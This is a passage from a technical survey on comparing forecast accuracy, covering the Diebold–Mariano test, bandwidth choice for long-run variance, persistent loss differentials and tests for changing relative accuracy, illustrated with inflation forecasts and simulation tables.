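The estimate can also be negative, in which case the standard error does not exist. For example, if the first three autocorrelations in a sample are all −0.2, the rule for four-quarter forecasts gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 times the variance. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) showed in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that negative estimates occur frequently with multi-step forecasts in samples of realistic size.

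The Bartlett method avoids negative estimates by giving more distant covariances less weight. Coroneo and Iacone give the covariance at lag j a weight of (M − j)/M, where M is the bandwidth. With M = 3, the covariance at lag 1 has a weight of 2/3, the one at lag 2 has a weight of 1/3, and those at longer lags have a weight of zero.

If the bandwidth is too short, the estimate misses much of the long-run variance. The table shows the result for a loss differential with mean zero and autocorrelation 0.85^j at lag j. Its true long-run variance is 12.3 times its variance. The calculation assumes the researcher knows the covariances exactly and uses the 1.96 threshold.

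| Bandwidth M | Long-run variance as a multiple of the variance | Rate of false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 37% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 24% |
| 12 | 6.9 | 14% |
| 20 | 8.7 | 10% |

A long bandwidth causes problems because the covariances have to be estimated. Estimates at long lags come from few pairs of observations, so they are noisy. Subtracting the sample average also forces the estimated covariances to sum to zero over all lags, whatever the true long-run variance, so the estimates at long lags tend to be too low. With 44 quarters of data, no bandwidth can both capture all the dependence and measure it precisely.

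### What the test assumes

The test requires a constant expected loss differential. It also requires the correlation between differentials to fade quickly relative to the sample length, so that their average converges to its expected value and is approximately normally distributed. A shift in the expected differential looks like persistence, just as a shift in average inflation does.

The requirement that correlation fades is reasonable when both forecasts are nearly optimal, because their errors then share shocks only over the forecast horizon. This requirement often fails in macroeconomics. According to *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026), loss differentials in empirical macroeconomic studies are typically positively autocorrelated. Coroneo and Iacone give three reasons: a forecaster may have aimed to minimise something other than squared error, the sample may be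 short, or one of the forecasts may be a naive benchmark.

Estimated parameters complicate the test further. Kenneth West showed in 1996 that it remains valid in large samples if the models are fitted to far more observations than the test period contains, or if the same loss, such as squared error, is used for both fitting and evaluation. But this result does not cover nested models, where one model is a special case of the other, as an AR(1) is of an AR(2). If the extra coefficients are zero, the two forecasts become identical as data accumulate, and both the average differential and its standard error shrink to zero. Todd Clark and Michael McCracken derived separate critical values for this case, and Estima, in its documentation for *DMARIANO*, advises users not to apply the ordinary test to nested models. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly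 Overlapping Models*, instead add a random perturbation to the numerator and denominator of the ratio. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White (2006) compared forecasting methods, including their estimation errors, instead of the underlying models. If the estimation window has a fixed length, those errors never vanish and the ordinary test applies even to nested models. Coroneo and Iacone rely on this argument, since a constant 2% is an AR(1) with φ = 0 and μ = 2. McCracken (2020) gave a counterexample in which a model is fitted once and never updated. The errors from that fit affect every later differential, so the average does not settle at its expected value however long the test period. Diebold holds that researchers who want to compare models, not forecasts, should use simpler tests on the full sample.

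### When the loss differential is close to a unit root

Coroneo and Iacone model the loss differential as a constant μ, its expected value, plus an AR(1) deviation with coefficient ρ. If its shocks have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average over T dates is approximately σ/((1 − ρ)√T). The ratio should therefore be around:

μ(1 − ρ)√T/σ

Suppose the loss differential follows an AR(1) process with coefficient ρ. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9, with the same mean and shocks of the same size, cuts the ratio of the mean differential to its standard error to about a fifth. Restoring that ratio would take about 25 times as many observations. The Diebold–Mariano test therefore loses power long before the differential reaches a unit root.

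At ρ = 1, the differential is a random walk around μ, and the standard deviation of its average grows with √T instead of shrinking. After 50 quarters it is about 4σ, which makes a true difference of one σ in expected loss hard to detect. Coroneo and Iacone proved that in this case the ratio has the same large-sample distribution whether or not μ is zero, so the test cannot distinguish a true null hypothesis from a false one. The same holds when ρ is slightly below 1 but the sample is too short to show that the differential returns to its mean.

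Highly persistent forecast errors make the Diebold–Mariano test reject too often. If the bandwidth M is a small fraction of the sample size T, the test statistic tends to grow with √(T/M), so the test rejects more and more often as the sample gets longer. If M is a large fraction of T, the statistic stops growing, but very high and very low values are still much more common than the critical values allow for.

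In the 2021 working-paper version, Coroneo and Iacone simulated loss differentials directly. With 50 observations and a unit root, a nominal 5% test rejected equal accuracy in 77.6% of samples when the expected differential was zero and in 77.7% when it equaled one standard deviation of the shocks.

In their published simulations, Coroneo and Iacone modeled the outcome as a constant plus a persistent predictor plus noise. They compared two flawed forecasts, one using only the predictor and the other only the constant. They chose the constant so that the forecasts were equally accurate on average, or so that the one using the predictor had a mean squared error lower by 1. They then varied φ, the persistence of the predictor, and ran 10,000 simulations for each case. All the tests used critical values designed for short samples, which are stricter than 1.96.

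With 50 observations and M = 3, a nominal 5% test rejected the true hypothesis of equal accuracy 31% of the time at φ = 0.9 and 50% at φ = 0.95. The table gives rejection rates for 100 observations.

| φ | Equally accurate, M = 4 | One better, M = 4 | Equally accurate, M = 100 | One better, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 99.5% | 4.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 87.1% | 4.7% | 62.9% |
| 0.75 | 9.8% | 33.6% | 6.6% | 18.0% |
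| 0.85 | 17.1% | 18.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.95 | 44.7% | 41.2% | 21.4% | 17.6% |

With a bandwidth of M = 4, power falls from 99.5% at φ = 0 to 18% at φ = 0.85, where the test rejects almost as often when the forecasts are equally accurate as when they are not. At φ = 0.9, it rejects more often when they are equally accurate. The apparent recovery of power at φ = 0.95 consists of false rejections. The longest possible bandwidth, M = 100, reduces false rejections but lowers power, and at φ = 0.85 the test rejects a false null hypothesis less often than a true one.

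Power falls in these simulations partly because a higher φ makes the predictor, and hence the loss differential, more variable, while the gap in mean squared error stays at 1. At φ = 0.85, this extra variability alone would lower power to roughly 29%. Autocorrelation lowers it further, to about 11% for a test that used the true long-run variance.

The loss differential in these simulations does not look like a unit root process. At φ = 0.9, noise hides much of the persistent part, and the first autocorrelation is only about 0.46. But later autocorrelations shrink by only a fifth per quarter, to 0.37, 0.30 and 0.24, so a researcher who checked only the first could miss the persistence.

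### An autoregression against a constant 2%

Four quarters ahead, the result of the euro-area comparison depends on the bandwidth. The table gives the ratios Coroneo and Iacone report for the AR(1) against the constant 2%, with the 5% critical values for each bandwidth.

| Bandwidth M | Ratio | 5% critical value | Equal accuracy rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.70 | 2.10 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.16 | Yes |
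| 6 | 1.90 | 2.37 | No |
| 44 | 2.99 | 4.81 | No |

The same data thus support opposite conclusions depending on the bandwidth, and readers of a paper that reported only one bandwidth would not know this. Coroneo and Iacone disregard the short bandwidths because they are the most likely to produce false rejections when the differential is this persistent, and they advise caution even with M = 6. A researcher who used the critical value 1.96 at every bandwidth would also reject with M = 44, where the ratio is high only because the estimated long-run variance is too low.

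They also estimated the long-run variance from the m slowest cycles in the loss differential. In a sample of 44 quarters, the three slowest cycles last 44, 22 and about 15 quarters. A small m corresponds to a long bandwidth. The critical value comes from Student's t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. The table shows how the comparison changes with the horizon, using M = 6 and m = 2.

| Quarters ahead | AR(1) mean squared error | Average differential | Its first autocorrelation | Ratio, M = 6 (critical value 2.37) | Ratio, m = 2 (critical value 2.78) |
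|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 1.283 | 0.86 | 2.89 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 1.068 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 0.710 | 0.708 | 0.83 | 1.90 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 1.045 | 0.373 | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 1.312 | 0.106 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

One quarter ahead, the constant's mean squared error was more than ten times that of the AR(1), yet the test with m = 2 does not reject equal accuracy. Coroneo and Iacone attribute this to a lack of power. Their explanation is convincing at this horizon because three of the four quarterly changes in the year-on-year rate are already known, which gives the AR(1) an advantage that does not depend on the test period.

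The test's wide standard error is easier to defend at four quarters ahead. Inflation averaged about 1.2% over these years, and the constant forecast was 0.77 points too high on average. This bias adds 0.59 to the constant's mean squared error, so most of the AR(1)'s lead of 0.71 comes from one long spell of low inflation. If inflation had averaged 2%, the lead would have been much smaller. Forty-four quarters from a single such spell are weak evidence about the next decade, so the standard error should be wide.

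### Why a worse benchmark can be harder to beat

A constant forecast's error is inflation minus the constant, so it is exactly as persistent as inflation. In the euro-area data, the first autocorrelation is 0.93 for the errors of the 2% forecast and 0.86 for its squared errors. The squared errors of the one-quarter AR(1) forecast have almost no autocorrelation (−0.09). The loss differential, which is the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors, also has a first autocorrelation of 0.86. A good forecast compared with a naive one therefore usually has a persistent loss differential, even if its own errors have little autocorrelation.

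A bad benchmark increases the average differential, which makes the difference easier to detect, but its persistent errors also increase the standard error. Suppose inflation is an AR(1) with φ = 0.9 and shocks of variance 1, and a forecaster who knows this equation makes one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 44 quarters. The table compares two competitors. One always forecasts the true average. The other uses the forecasts from the equation but adds an independent random error with variance 1 each quarter.

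| Competitor | Its mean squared error | Expected differential | Standard error | Expected ratio | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at the true average | 5.3 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 26% |
| Good forecast plus random mistakes | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 77% |

The constant is much less accurate, but the test detects this only about a quarter of the time. The loss differential against the constant has autocorrelations of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.53 at the first three lags, while the loss differential against the other competitor has none. These figures assume that the true long-run variance is known, so the choice of bandwidth does not explain the difference in power.

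Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, found the same mechanism in forecasts of US unemployment. They compared the median current-quarter forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, with a no-change forecast for 2007–2016. The first autocorrelation was 0.26 for the survey's errors, 0.70 for the no-change errors and 0.67 for the loss differential. The ratio was 2.83 under the h − 1 rule, which uses no covariances for a current-quarter forecast, and 1.81 with a bandwidth of 6.

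Failing to reject equal accuracy is therefore a poor reason to prefer the naive forecast. In *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, Costantini and Kunst observe that adding a test such as Diebold and Mariano's to a model comparison tends to increase support for the simpler model. Strong persistence in the loss differential strengthens this tendency until false rejections become the dominant effect.

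### Checking the loss differential

A researcher can start by plotting the loss differential and its autocorrelations at several lags. The simulations in the 2021 working paper show what to expect for a differential that follows an AR(1). With 50 observations and m = 3, a nominal 5% test of equally accurate forecasts rejected at these rates:

| Autocorrelation of the differential (ρ) | Rate of false rejections |
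|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.75 | 10% |
| 0.85 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 42% |

Estimated autocorrelations are too low on average in short samples, for the same reason that estimates of inflation persistence are. With 44 observations, a true autocorrelation of about 0.93 would typically produce an estimate of 0.85, and at 0.93 the test falsely rejects about a third of the time.

Coroneo and Iacone also recommend testing the loss differential for a unit root and treating a failure to reject as a warning sign. The test did not reject a unit root at the 5% level at any of the eight horizons in the comparison with the constant 2% forecast. Coroneo and Iacone warn that the Diebold–Mariano test is unreliable when dependence is this strong. The differentials may still not have a unit root, because with only 44 observations such tests often fail to reject one even when there is none.

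A loss differential can be stationary and still persistent enough to distort the Diebold–Mariano test. Five quarters ahead, for example, the differential between the AR(1) and a ten-year rolling average had a first autocorrelation of 0.84, even though the unit-root test rejected the null of a unit root.

### Critical values for short samples

The 1.96 threshold is correct only if the estimated long-run variance is very close to the true one. In a short sample it is not, and the error in the denominator makes extreme ratios more common. Fixed-smoothing critical values allow for this by treating the bandwidth as a fixed share of the sample, b = M/T, instead of one that becomes negligible as the sample grows. Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang showed that, for the Bartlett method, the 5% critical value is approximately:

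1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³

With 128 observations and M = 5, the critical value is 2.08. For the method based on the slowest cycles, the critical values come from the t distribution used above.

Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a software package for these tests, measured the improvement by simulation. They compared two equally accurate forecasts, zero and a rolling average, 12 periods ahead. The table gives the rejection rates of nominal 5% tests.

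| Method | 75 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| h − 1 rule, threshold 1.96 | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| h − 1 rule with small-sample correction | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Bartlett, long bandwidth, threshold 1.96 | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| Bartlett, long bandwidth, fixed-smoothing critical value | 5.2% | 3.8% |

The last two methods compute the same ratio, so the difference between 11.8% and 5.2% comes only from the critical value. A longer bandwidth helps little if a researcher keeps the 1.96 threshold. In this design, though, the persistent part of the loss differential is small compared with the noise. Coroneo and Iacone's simulations use fixed-smoothing critical values and still produce false rejection rates of 31% and 50%. These critical values correct for uncertainty in the long-run variance estimate, but not for covariances that the estimate misses because the sample is too short.

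Stricter critical values change some published conclusions about inflation forecasts. Coroneo and Iacone (2020) compared the US survey's forecasts of GDP deflator inflation with a no-change forecast. For 2007–2016, at four quarters ahead, the Diebold–Mariano ratio was 3.13 under the original method, far above the critical value of 1.96. With a bandwidth of 6, it was 2.31, just below the stricter critical value of 2.41. Over the full 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, the survey's advantage at that horizon remained significant at the 5% level.

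### Reporting several bandwidths

Because the choice of bandwidth can decide the result, a researcher should report results for more than one. Shin and Schor's package plots the test result for a range of bandwidths. For each bandwidth, it estimates the rate of false rejections by fitting a time-series model to the loss differential and simulating from it, then compares this rate with the loss of power. When they compared the US survey's current-quarter forecasts of output growth with a no-change forecast for 2007–2016, only bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3 led to a rejection of equal accuracy, whereas every bandwidth did for forecasts of unemployment four quarters ahead in 1987–1996.

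Agreement across bandwidths is reassuring but not conclusive, since every bandwidth can produce false rejections when there is a unit root. The simulated error rates also depend on a model fitted to the same few observations, and that model may understate the persistence. Trying many bandwidths and reporting a rejection at any of them makes false rejections more likely, just as searching over split dates does. It is safer to choose a main bandwidth in advance and use the others as a check.

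A confidence interval also gives more information than whether the test rejects. For the euro area at four quarters ahead, the 95% interval for the expected differential with M = 6 runs from −0.17 to 1.59, so the data are compatible with the AR(1) being slightly worse than the constant, and also with a lead twice as large as the one observed. With M = 2, the interval is narrower, from 0.16 to 1.26, but that bandwidth ignores most of the autocorrelation.

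Other methods also have limits. Automatic rules choose a longer bandwidth when the differential is more persistent, which avoids the worst errors but does not make the test reliable. A block bootstrap, which builds artificial samples from stretches of consecutive differentials, performed about as well as fixed-smoothing critical values in Coroneo and Iacone's 2020 simulations. However, earlier work they cite suggests that it too fails when dependence is strong relative to the sample size. Ulrich Müller devised a reliable test for very persistent data, but it needs more observations than most forecast comparisons have. Newer sequential tests need no assumption about dependence, but they require the loss differential to have a known maximum size, and squared errors have no maximum.

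## Comparing forecasts whose relative accuracy changes over time

The Diebold–Mariano test requires the expected loss differential to be the same at every date, but inflation models have been more accurate than their benchmarks in some periods and less accurate in others. When relative accuracy can change, a researcher may want to know whether two forecasts were equally accurate at every date, whether they were equally accurate on average, or when their relative accuracy changed.

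Two forecasts can be equally accurate on average but not in any single quarter. This happens, for example, when the expected loss differential is +1 for 20 quarters and −1 for the next 20, with independent noise of variance 1 added each quarter.

### Which test answers which question

Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, propose two tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate at every date. The fluctuation test tracks the loss differential over a moving window, and the one-time reversal test checks for a single lasting change in which forecast is more accurate. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2023), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, test whether relative accuracy depends on an observable state of the economy, such as output growth. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence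 of Instabilities*, apply the break tests of Andrews and of Bai and Perron to the mean of the loss differential.

Two other tests concern average relative accuracy. Harvey and colleagues modified the Diebold–Mariano test to allow for a changing mean. Richter and Smetanina (2020), in *Forecast Evaluation and Selection in Unstable Environments*, give volatile periods less weight.

| Test | Null hypothesis: the expected loss differential is | Alternative |
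|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano | zero at every date | constant but not zero |
| Fluctuation | zero at every date | not zero at some date |
| One-time reversal | zero at every date | not zero, with or without one lasting change |
| Odendahl and colleagues | zero in every state of the economy | not zero in some state |
| Martins and Perron | constant, at any value | different after one or more dates |
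| Harvey and colleagues | zero on average over the test period | not zero on average |
| Richter and Smetanina | zero on average after dividing by its standard deviation at each date | not zero on that average |

In the 40-quarter example, Harvey and colleagues' null hypothesis is true, but the fluctuation test's is false. Rejecting the hypothesis that two forecasts are equally accurate at every date therefore does not establish that either was better overall.

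Giacomini and White also proposed a stricter test, whose null hypothesis is that nothing known at the forecast date helps predict which forecast will do better. For squared errors, the loss differential between forecasts f₁ and f₂ of an outcome y is:

(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = 2(f₂ − f₁)(y − (f₁ + f₂)/2)

The expected difference between two forecasts' squared errors, given the information available when they are made, is zero only if the forecasts are identical or the best possible forecast lies exactly halfway between them. If an autoregression forecasts 3% and the benchmark forecasts 2%, the best forecast would have to be 2.5%, and it would have to be the midpoint at every other date when the two differ. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2020) examines how restrictive this hypothesis of equal accuracy is. *Tests of Conditional Predictive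 Ability* (McCracken, 2020) constructs a case in which the hypothesis holds, to show how unlikely it is, and finds that the test typically has low power. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that two forecasts are equally accurate.

### The fluctuation test

For each date t, the researcher takes the m loss differentials centred on t and computes a Diebold–Mariano ratio from them:

F(t) = (average differential in the window) / (standard error of that average)

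The test statistic is the largest absolute value of F(t) across all windows. Taking the maximum raises the critical value well above 1.96, by an amount that depends on the share of the test period that each window covers.

The table shows how window length affects the 40-quarter example, assuming the researcher knows the noise variance. The expected ratio is for the window where one forecast's lead is clearest, and the critical values are approximate.

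| Window (quarters) | Expected ratio | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 28 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 32 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 40 (the whole period) | 0 | 2.0 |

Short windows give noisy estimates, and long ones mix quarters from before and after the change. The best window is as long as the period when one forecast was more accurate, but nobody knows that length in advance. Trying several windows and reporting the strongest result would produce too many false findings, just as searching over split dates does, so the researcher should choose a length beforehand.

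The test can also reject when one forecast is more accurate by a constant margin, so the researcher should plot F(t) to see whether the margin changed. Each value is centred on its window, so the plot ends half a window before the last observation. With a 12-quarter window, that gap is about six quarters, which makes the test slow to detect a recent change.

*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) applies the same idea to forecasts of US inflation two quarters ahead from the Federal Reserve and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. It tests each set of forecasts against actual inflation, not against the other set, by regressing the forecast error on a constant and the forecast. Both coefficients should be zero if the forecasts have no systematic error.

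Over the full sample, the standard test did not reject either the Federal Reserve's forecasts (p = 0.81) or the survey's (p = 0.80). Both sets had been too low in the 1970s and too high for about two decades after 1980, so the errors cancelled out. When Rossi repeated the test in rolling windows and used the largest statistic, it rejected both sets at the 5% level.

Rossi compared two forecasts of the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. One assumed no change, and the other used uncovered interest parity, the theory that exchange rates move to offset differences in interest rates. Their mean squared errors since 1973 were almost equal, at 0.0245 for no change and 0.0249 for parity. The fluctuation test showed that the parity forecast was more accurate in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

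### The one-time reversal test

If the lead changed once and for good, a test that splits the sample at the change uses the data better than a moving window. Giacomini and Rossi's one-time reversal test tries each date t in the middle 70% of the test period. With independent differentials of variance σ², the statistic is:

W(t) = (n₁a₁² + n₂a₂²)/σ²

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of quarters up to and after t, and a₁ and a₂ are the average differentials in those two periods. The test uses the largest W(t), and the t at which it occurs is the estimated date of the reversal.

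W(t) can be split into two terms. With a the average over all n quarters, it equals:

W(t) = na²/σ² + (n₁n₂/n)(a₁ − a₂)²/σ²

The term na²/σ² is the square of the Diebold–Mariano ratio and measures the average lead. The other term measures the change in the lead. Ignoring noise, the two terms in the 40-quarter example are 0 and 40 at the true date, and the 5% critical value for their sum is about 9.8. The sum falls to 24 at a date five quarters too early, so a change this large is fairly easy to date.

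A single split works less well if the lead changes and then changes back. Martins and Perron's approach allows for several changes. Its null hypothesis is a constant differential, so it also distinguishes a change in the lead from a constant lead. The reversal test would reject in either case.

The estimate of σ², the long-run variance, must come from deviations around the two separate averages, as it does in Rossi's regression version of the test. Deviations around the overall average would include the reversal. With a bandwidth of 6, that would raise the estimate from 1 to about 6 and lower the statistic from 40 to less than 7, below the critical value.

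### Testing the average when the mean moves

The same problem affects the Diebold–Mariano test, which estimates the long-run variance from deviations around the overall average and so treats a change in the expected differential as persistent noise. Harvey and colleagues proved that the estimate then exceeds the true value by an amount that grows with the bandwidth. For the Bartlett method with bandwidth M, the excess in a long sample is about M × V, where V is the variance of the expected differential over time.

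In the 40-quarter example V is 1, so the formula gives an estimate of 1 + 6 = 7 for M = 6. In a sample this short the expected estimate is about 6, partly because pairs of quarters on opposite sides of the change have differentials of opposite sign. The true long-run variance is 1, so the standard error is almost 2.5 times too large. Increasing the bandwidth to 12, a sensible precaution against persistence, raises the estimate to about 9.

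Because the standard error is so large, the test almost never rejects. When the average differential is zero, a nominal 5% test would reject less than once in 100,000 samples. It also misses real differences. If the expected differential is +1.5 and then −0.5, one forecast is better by 0.5 on average. A test using the true long-run variance would detect this 88% of the time, but the standard test with M = 6 would detect it only about 5%.

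Harvey and colleagues keep the overall average in the numerator and change only the variance estimate:

1. For each date, compute a weighted average of the surrounding loss differentials, with weights that follow a bell curve.
2. Subtract this local average from the differential at that date.
3. Estimate the long-run variance from what remains.
4. Divide the overall average by the resulting standard error.
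5. Compare the ratio with critical values simulated for the same sample size and settings.

The simulated critical values matter because a local average picks up some of the noise along with the changing mean, so the variance estimate is too low in short samples.

They tested the method on simulated differentials with independent noise of variance 1 and a mean that moved smoothly from −a to a around the middle of the sample. The forecasts were equally accurate on average, so a 5% test should have rejected equal accuracy 5% of the time. The table gives the results for 150 observations.

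| a | Standard test | Modified test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 4.9% |

Even a shift from −0.5 to 0.5, which is hard to see in a plot of such noisy data, nearly eliminated rejections by the standard test. When one forecast was better on average, the standard test lost power as the mean moved more, while the modified test's power hardly changed. When the mean was constant, the two tests had almost the same power. The modified test's rejection rate stayed between 5% and 8% when the standard deviation of the noise changed by a factor of three or six during the sample.

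Neither of their applications concerns inflation. For UK house prices from 1991 to 2023, they compared an autoregression with a model based on the ratio of rents to prices. By mean absolute error, the modified test favoured the autoregression one quarter ahead (p = 0.036), while the standard test found no significant difference (p = 0.211). Five quarters ahead, the modified test favoured the rent model with a p-value of 0.052, compared with 0.116 for the standard test. The two tests differed most at the horizons where the expected loss differential had changed most over time.

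For US output growth from 1982 to 2019, the expected loss differential between the Survey of Professional Forecasters and an autoregression varied less, and the tests mostly agreed. The main exception was squared errors five quarters ahead, where the p-value in favour of the survey was 0.008 with the modified test and 0.065 with the standard test.

The modified test has a serious weakness for inflation forecasts, because a local average cannot separate a moving mean from a persistent differential. If the differential wanders slowly around a constant mean of zero, the local average follows these swings, and subtracting it removes most of the variance that the standard error should reflect.

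The most persistent autoregressive component that Harvey and colleagues simulated had a coefficient of 0.5. At that coefficient, with 75 observations, the modified test rejected a true null hypothesis 8–9% of the time. In Coroneo and Iacone's euro-area comparison, the differential had a first autocorrelation of about 0.85 and covered only 44 quarters. By an approximate calculation, the modified test with the same settings would reject a true null hypothesis there roughly half the time.

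A researcher therefore has to judge why the differential moves slowly, and 44 quarters of data are rarely enough to tell. Subtracting a local average makes sense if a known event, such as a new monetary regime, changed the expected differential once, but a long bandwidth is safer if the differential drifts because the benchmark's errors are persistent.

### Giving volatile periods less weight

The most volatile years dominate an average of squared errors. Richter and Smetanina reduce the influence of those years by dividing the expected difference between two forecasts' losses at each date by the standard deviation of that difference before averaging. They estimate the expected difference and its standard deviation with local regressions that let the difference depend on its own recent values.

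Stock and Watson's results for US inflation illustrate how much the weighting matters. Their figures imply that the mean squared error of an unemployment Phillips curve was 2.25 lower than that of a forecast equal to last year's inflation in 1977–1984, but 0.20 higher in 1993–2000. A simple average of the two periods favours the Phillips curve by about 1.0. If the standard deviation of the differential is proportional to the average mean squared error of the two forecasts, which was 5.8 in the earlier period and 0.66 in the later one, we can divide each period's differential by that average. The Phillips curve's scaled leads are then 0.39 and −0.30, so the weighted average is close to zero.

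The right average depends on the purpose of the comparison. A central bank that loses more from large errors has reason to use the unweighted average, while a researcher who wants to know which model described inflation better in most years may prefer the weighted one. Harvey and colleagues object that the weighted test can reject equal accuracy even when two forecasts have equal average losses, so it is uninformative about average loss.

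Richter and Smetanina also wanted to avoid choosing a split date. They forecast the daily variance of IBM's share returns with two versions of a standard volatility model, one assuming normally distributed shocks and the other allowing more extreme ones. Depending on where the test period began, the Diebold–Mariano test favoured one version, the other or neither. Their method starts forecasting after the first 100 observations and uses all the forecasts, with less weight on early ones if estimation error makes them noisy.

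This requirement is a problem for quarterly inflation, where 100 observations span 25 years. The method also excludes nested models because it uses an expanding window, so it can't be used to compare an autoregression with a constant, one of the most common comparisons for inflation.

### Linking the lead to the state of the economy

One forecast can overtake another in accuracy even when no coefficient changes. Suppose a Phillips curve has four more coefficients than its benchmark, estimated from 40 quarters of data, and shocks have a variance of 1. Estimating the extra coefficients adds about 4/40 = 0.10 to its mean squared error. If unemployment has a coefficient of 0.3 and a variance of 2, including it reduces the error by 0.3² × 2 = 0.18, so the Phillips curve is more accurate. If the variance of unemployment falls to 0.5, the reduction is only 0.045 and the benchmark is more accurate.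 Rossi argues more generally that changing coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for changing accuracy, and that researchers should therefore test the forecasts directly.

If the lead depends on something observable, a researcher can model it. Odendahl and colleagues use the equation:

loss differential = μ + θ × (1 if S ≥ γ, otherwise 0) + noise

S is a variable such as output growth at the forecast date. The lead is μ when S is below the threshold γ and μ + θ when it is above. The null hypothesis is that μ and θ are both zero. The test computes a statistic for every candidate threshold between the 15th and 85th percentiles of S, then takes the largest or an average of these statistics. Its critical values are simulated to account for the search over thresholds. The test can use the most recent observations because the search excludes extreme values of S as thresholds instead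 of excluding the first and last dates.

Stock and Watson found that Phillips curves did well when unemployment was far above or below its trend. To capture this kind of pattern, the method can replace the threshold with 1 − exp(−τ(S − γ)²), which rises as S moves away from γ in either direction. With τ = 1 and γ = 0, it is 0.22 for an unemployment gap of half a point and 0.89 for a gap of 1.5 points. Stock and Watson chose their 1.5-point threshold after looking at a plot of the errors, whereas this test accounts for the threshold being unknown.

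In simulations for the working-paper version, Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021) let the state vary independently from one period to the next. The fluctuation test and the Diebold–Mariano test had almost no power, because every window contained both states and the gains and losses cancelled. The fluctuation test might do better if states last longer. The new test detected the difference, but with only 50 forecasts its average version rejected a true null hypothesis about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 200 forecasts the rate was 6–7%.

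Odendahl and colleagues applied the new test to forecasts of the extra return on US shares over safe assets from 1966 to 2011, comparing the historical average with a model that uses the gap between long- and short-term interest rates. Neither the Diebold–Mariano test (p = 0.57) nor the fluctuation test at the 10% level rejected equal accuracy, but the new test did (p = 0.02–0.03). The model's mean squared error was 5% lower than that of the historical average when output growth was low and 4% higher when growth was higher.

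This was the only one of seven predictors for which the test found a difference in accuracy. If none of the seven had any value and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or less. Other researchers had already linked this predictor to recessions, which makes a chance result somewhat less likely. Odendahl and colleagues also measured growth with estimates published in 2021, which a forecaster in 1975 did not have. A researcher who tied inflation forecasts to the unemployment gap would face the same problem.

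*Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025) extends this approach to more than two forecasts. It adapts a procedure for finding the group of best methods so that the group can differ between economic conditions, such as financial stress and calm.

### Whether an average over regimes is worth testing

Rossi argues that local measures of accuracy are more appropriate than averages when performance is unstable. If the difference in accuracy between two forecasts is +1 in one half of the sample and −1 in the other, the average is zero, which describes neither half. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli add that tests of the average have little power when one forecast is more accurate for only a fraction of the sample, and that very short episodes of this kind need a separate test.

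Harvey and colleagues reply that people usually report average accuracy, so readers need to know whether a difference in it is significant. They acknowledge that the result applies only to the period studied, since forecasts that are equally accurate on average over one period may not be over another.

The argument for testing the average is strongest for questions about the past, such as which of two institutions forecast inflation better between 2000 and 2025. It is weaker for choosing a method for the next decade. For example, the expected differential might be +1.5 for 20 quarters and −0.5 for the next 20. If the researcher treats those two regimes as fixed, the average of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.16 and is clearly significant. But if each regime was a random draw, with +1.5 and −0.5 equally likely, the standard error is about 0.73, and an average of 0.5 could easily be due to chance.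 The modified test uses the smaller standard error, so a significant result is not a reason to expect the same forecast to be more accurate in future.

To choose between forecasts, Richter and Smetanina estimate the probability that each one will have the smaller loss in the next period. They choose a forecast only if the confidence interval for its probability lies entirely above one half. The estimate relies mainly on the latest part of the sample, which makes it more relevant than a long average but noisier.

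A forecaster who expects the lead to keep changing can also average the two forecasts. The squared error of the averaged forecast equals the mean of the two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. If the forecasts are 2% and 5% and inflation is 3%, the squared errors are 1 and 4, with a mean of 2.5, while the averaged forecast of 3.5% has a squared error of 0.25. The averaged forecast can still be less accurate than the better of the two, but its squared error is never larger than the expected squared error from picking one at random. In Rossi's survey, combinations of forecasts were consistently among the most accurate methods for a wide range of economic variables.

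## Comparing forecasts across short, extreme episodes

The fluctuation test suits changes in relative accuracy that last for a sizeable part of the test period. The economic collapse and rebound of 2020 took two or three quarters, but forecast errors from those quarters can outweigh those from many ordinary years. The inflation surge that followed lasted about two years. Researchers disagree about whether to keep such episodes in a comparison, report them separately or leave them out.

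### One enormous loss differential

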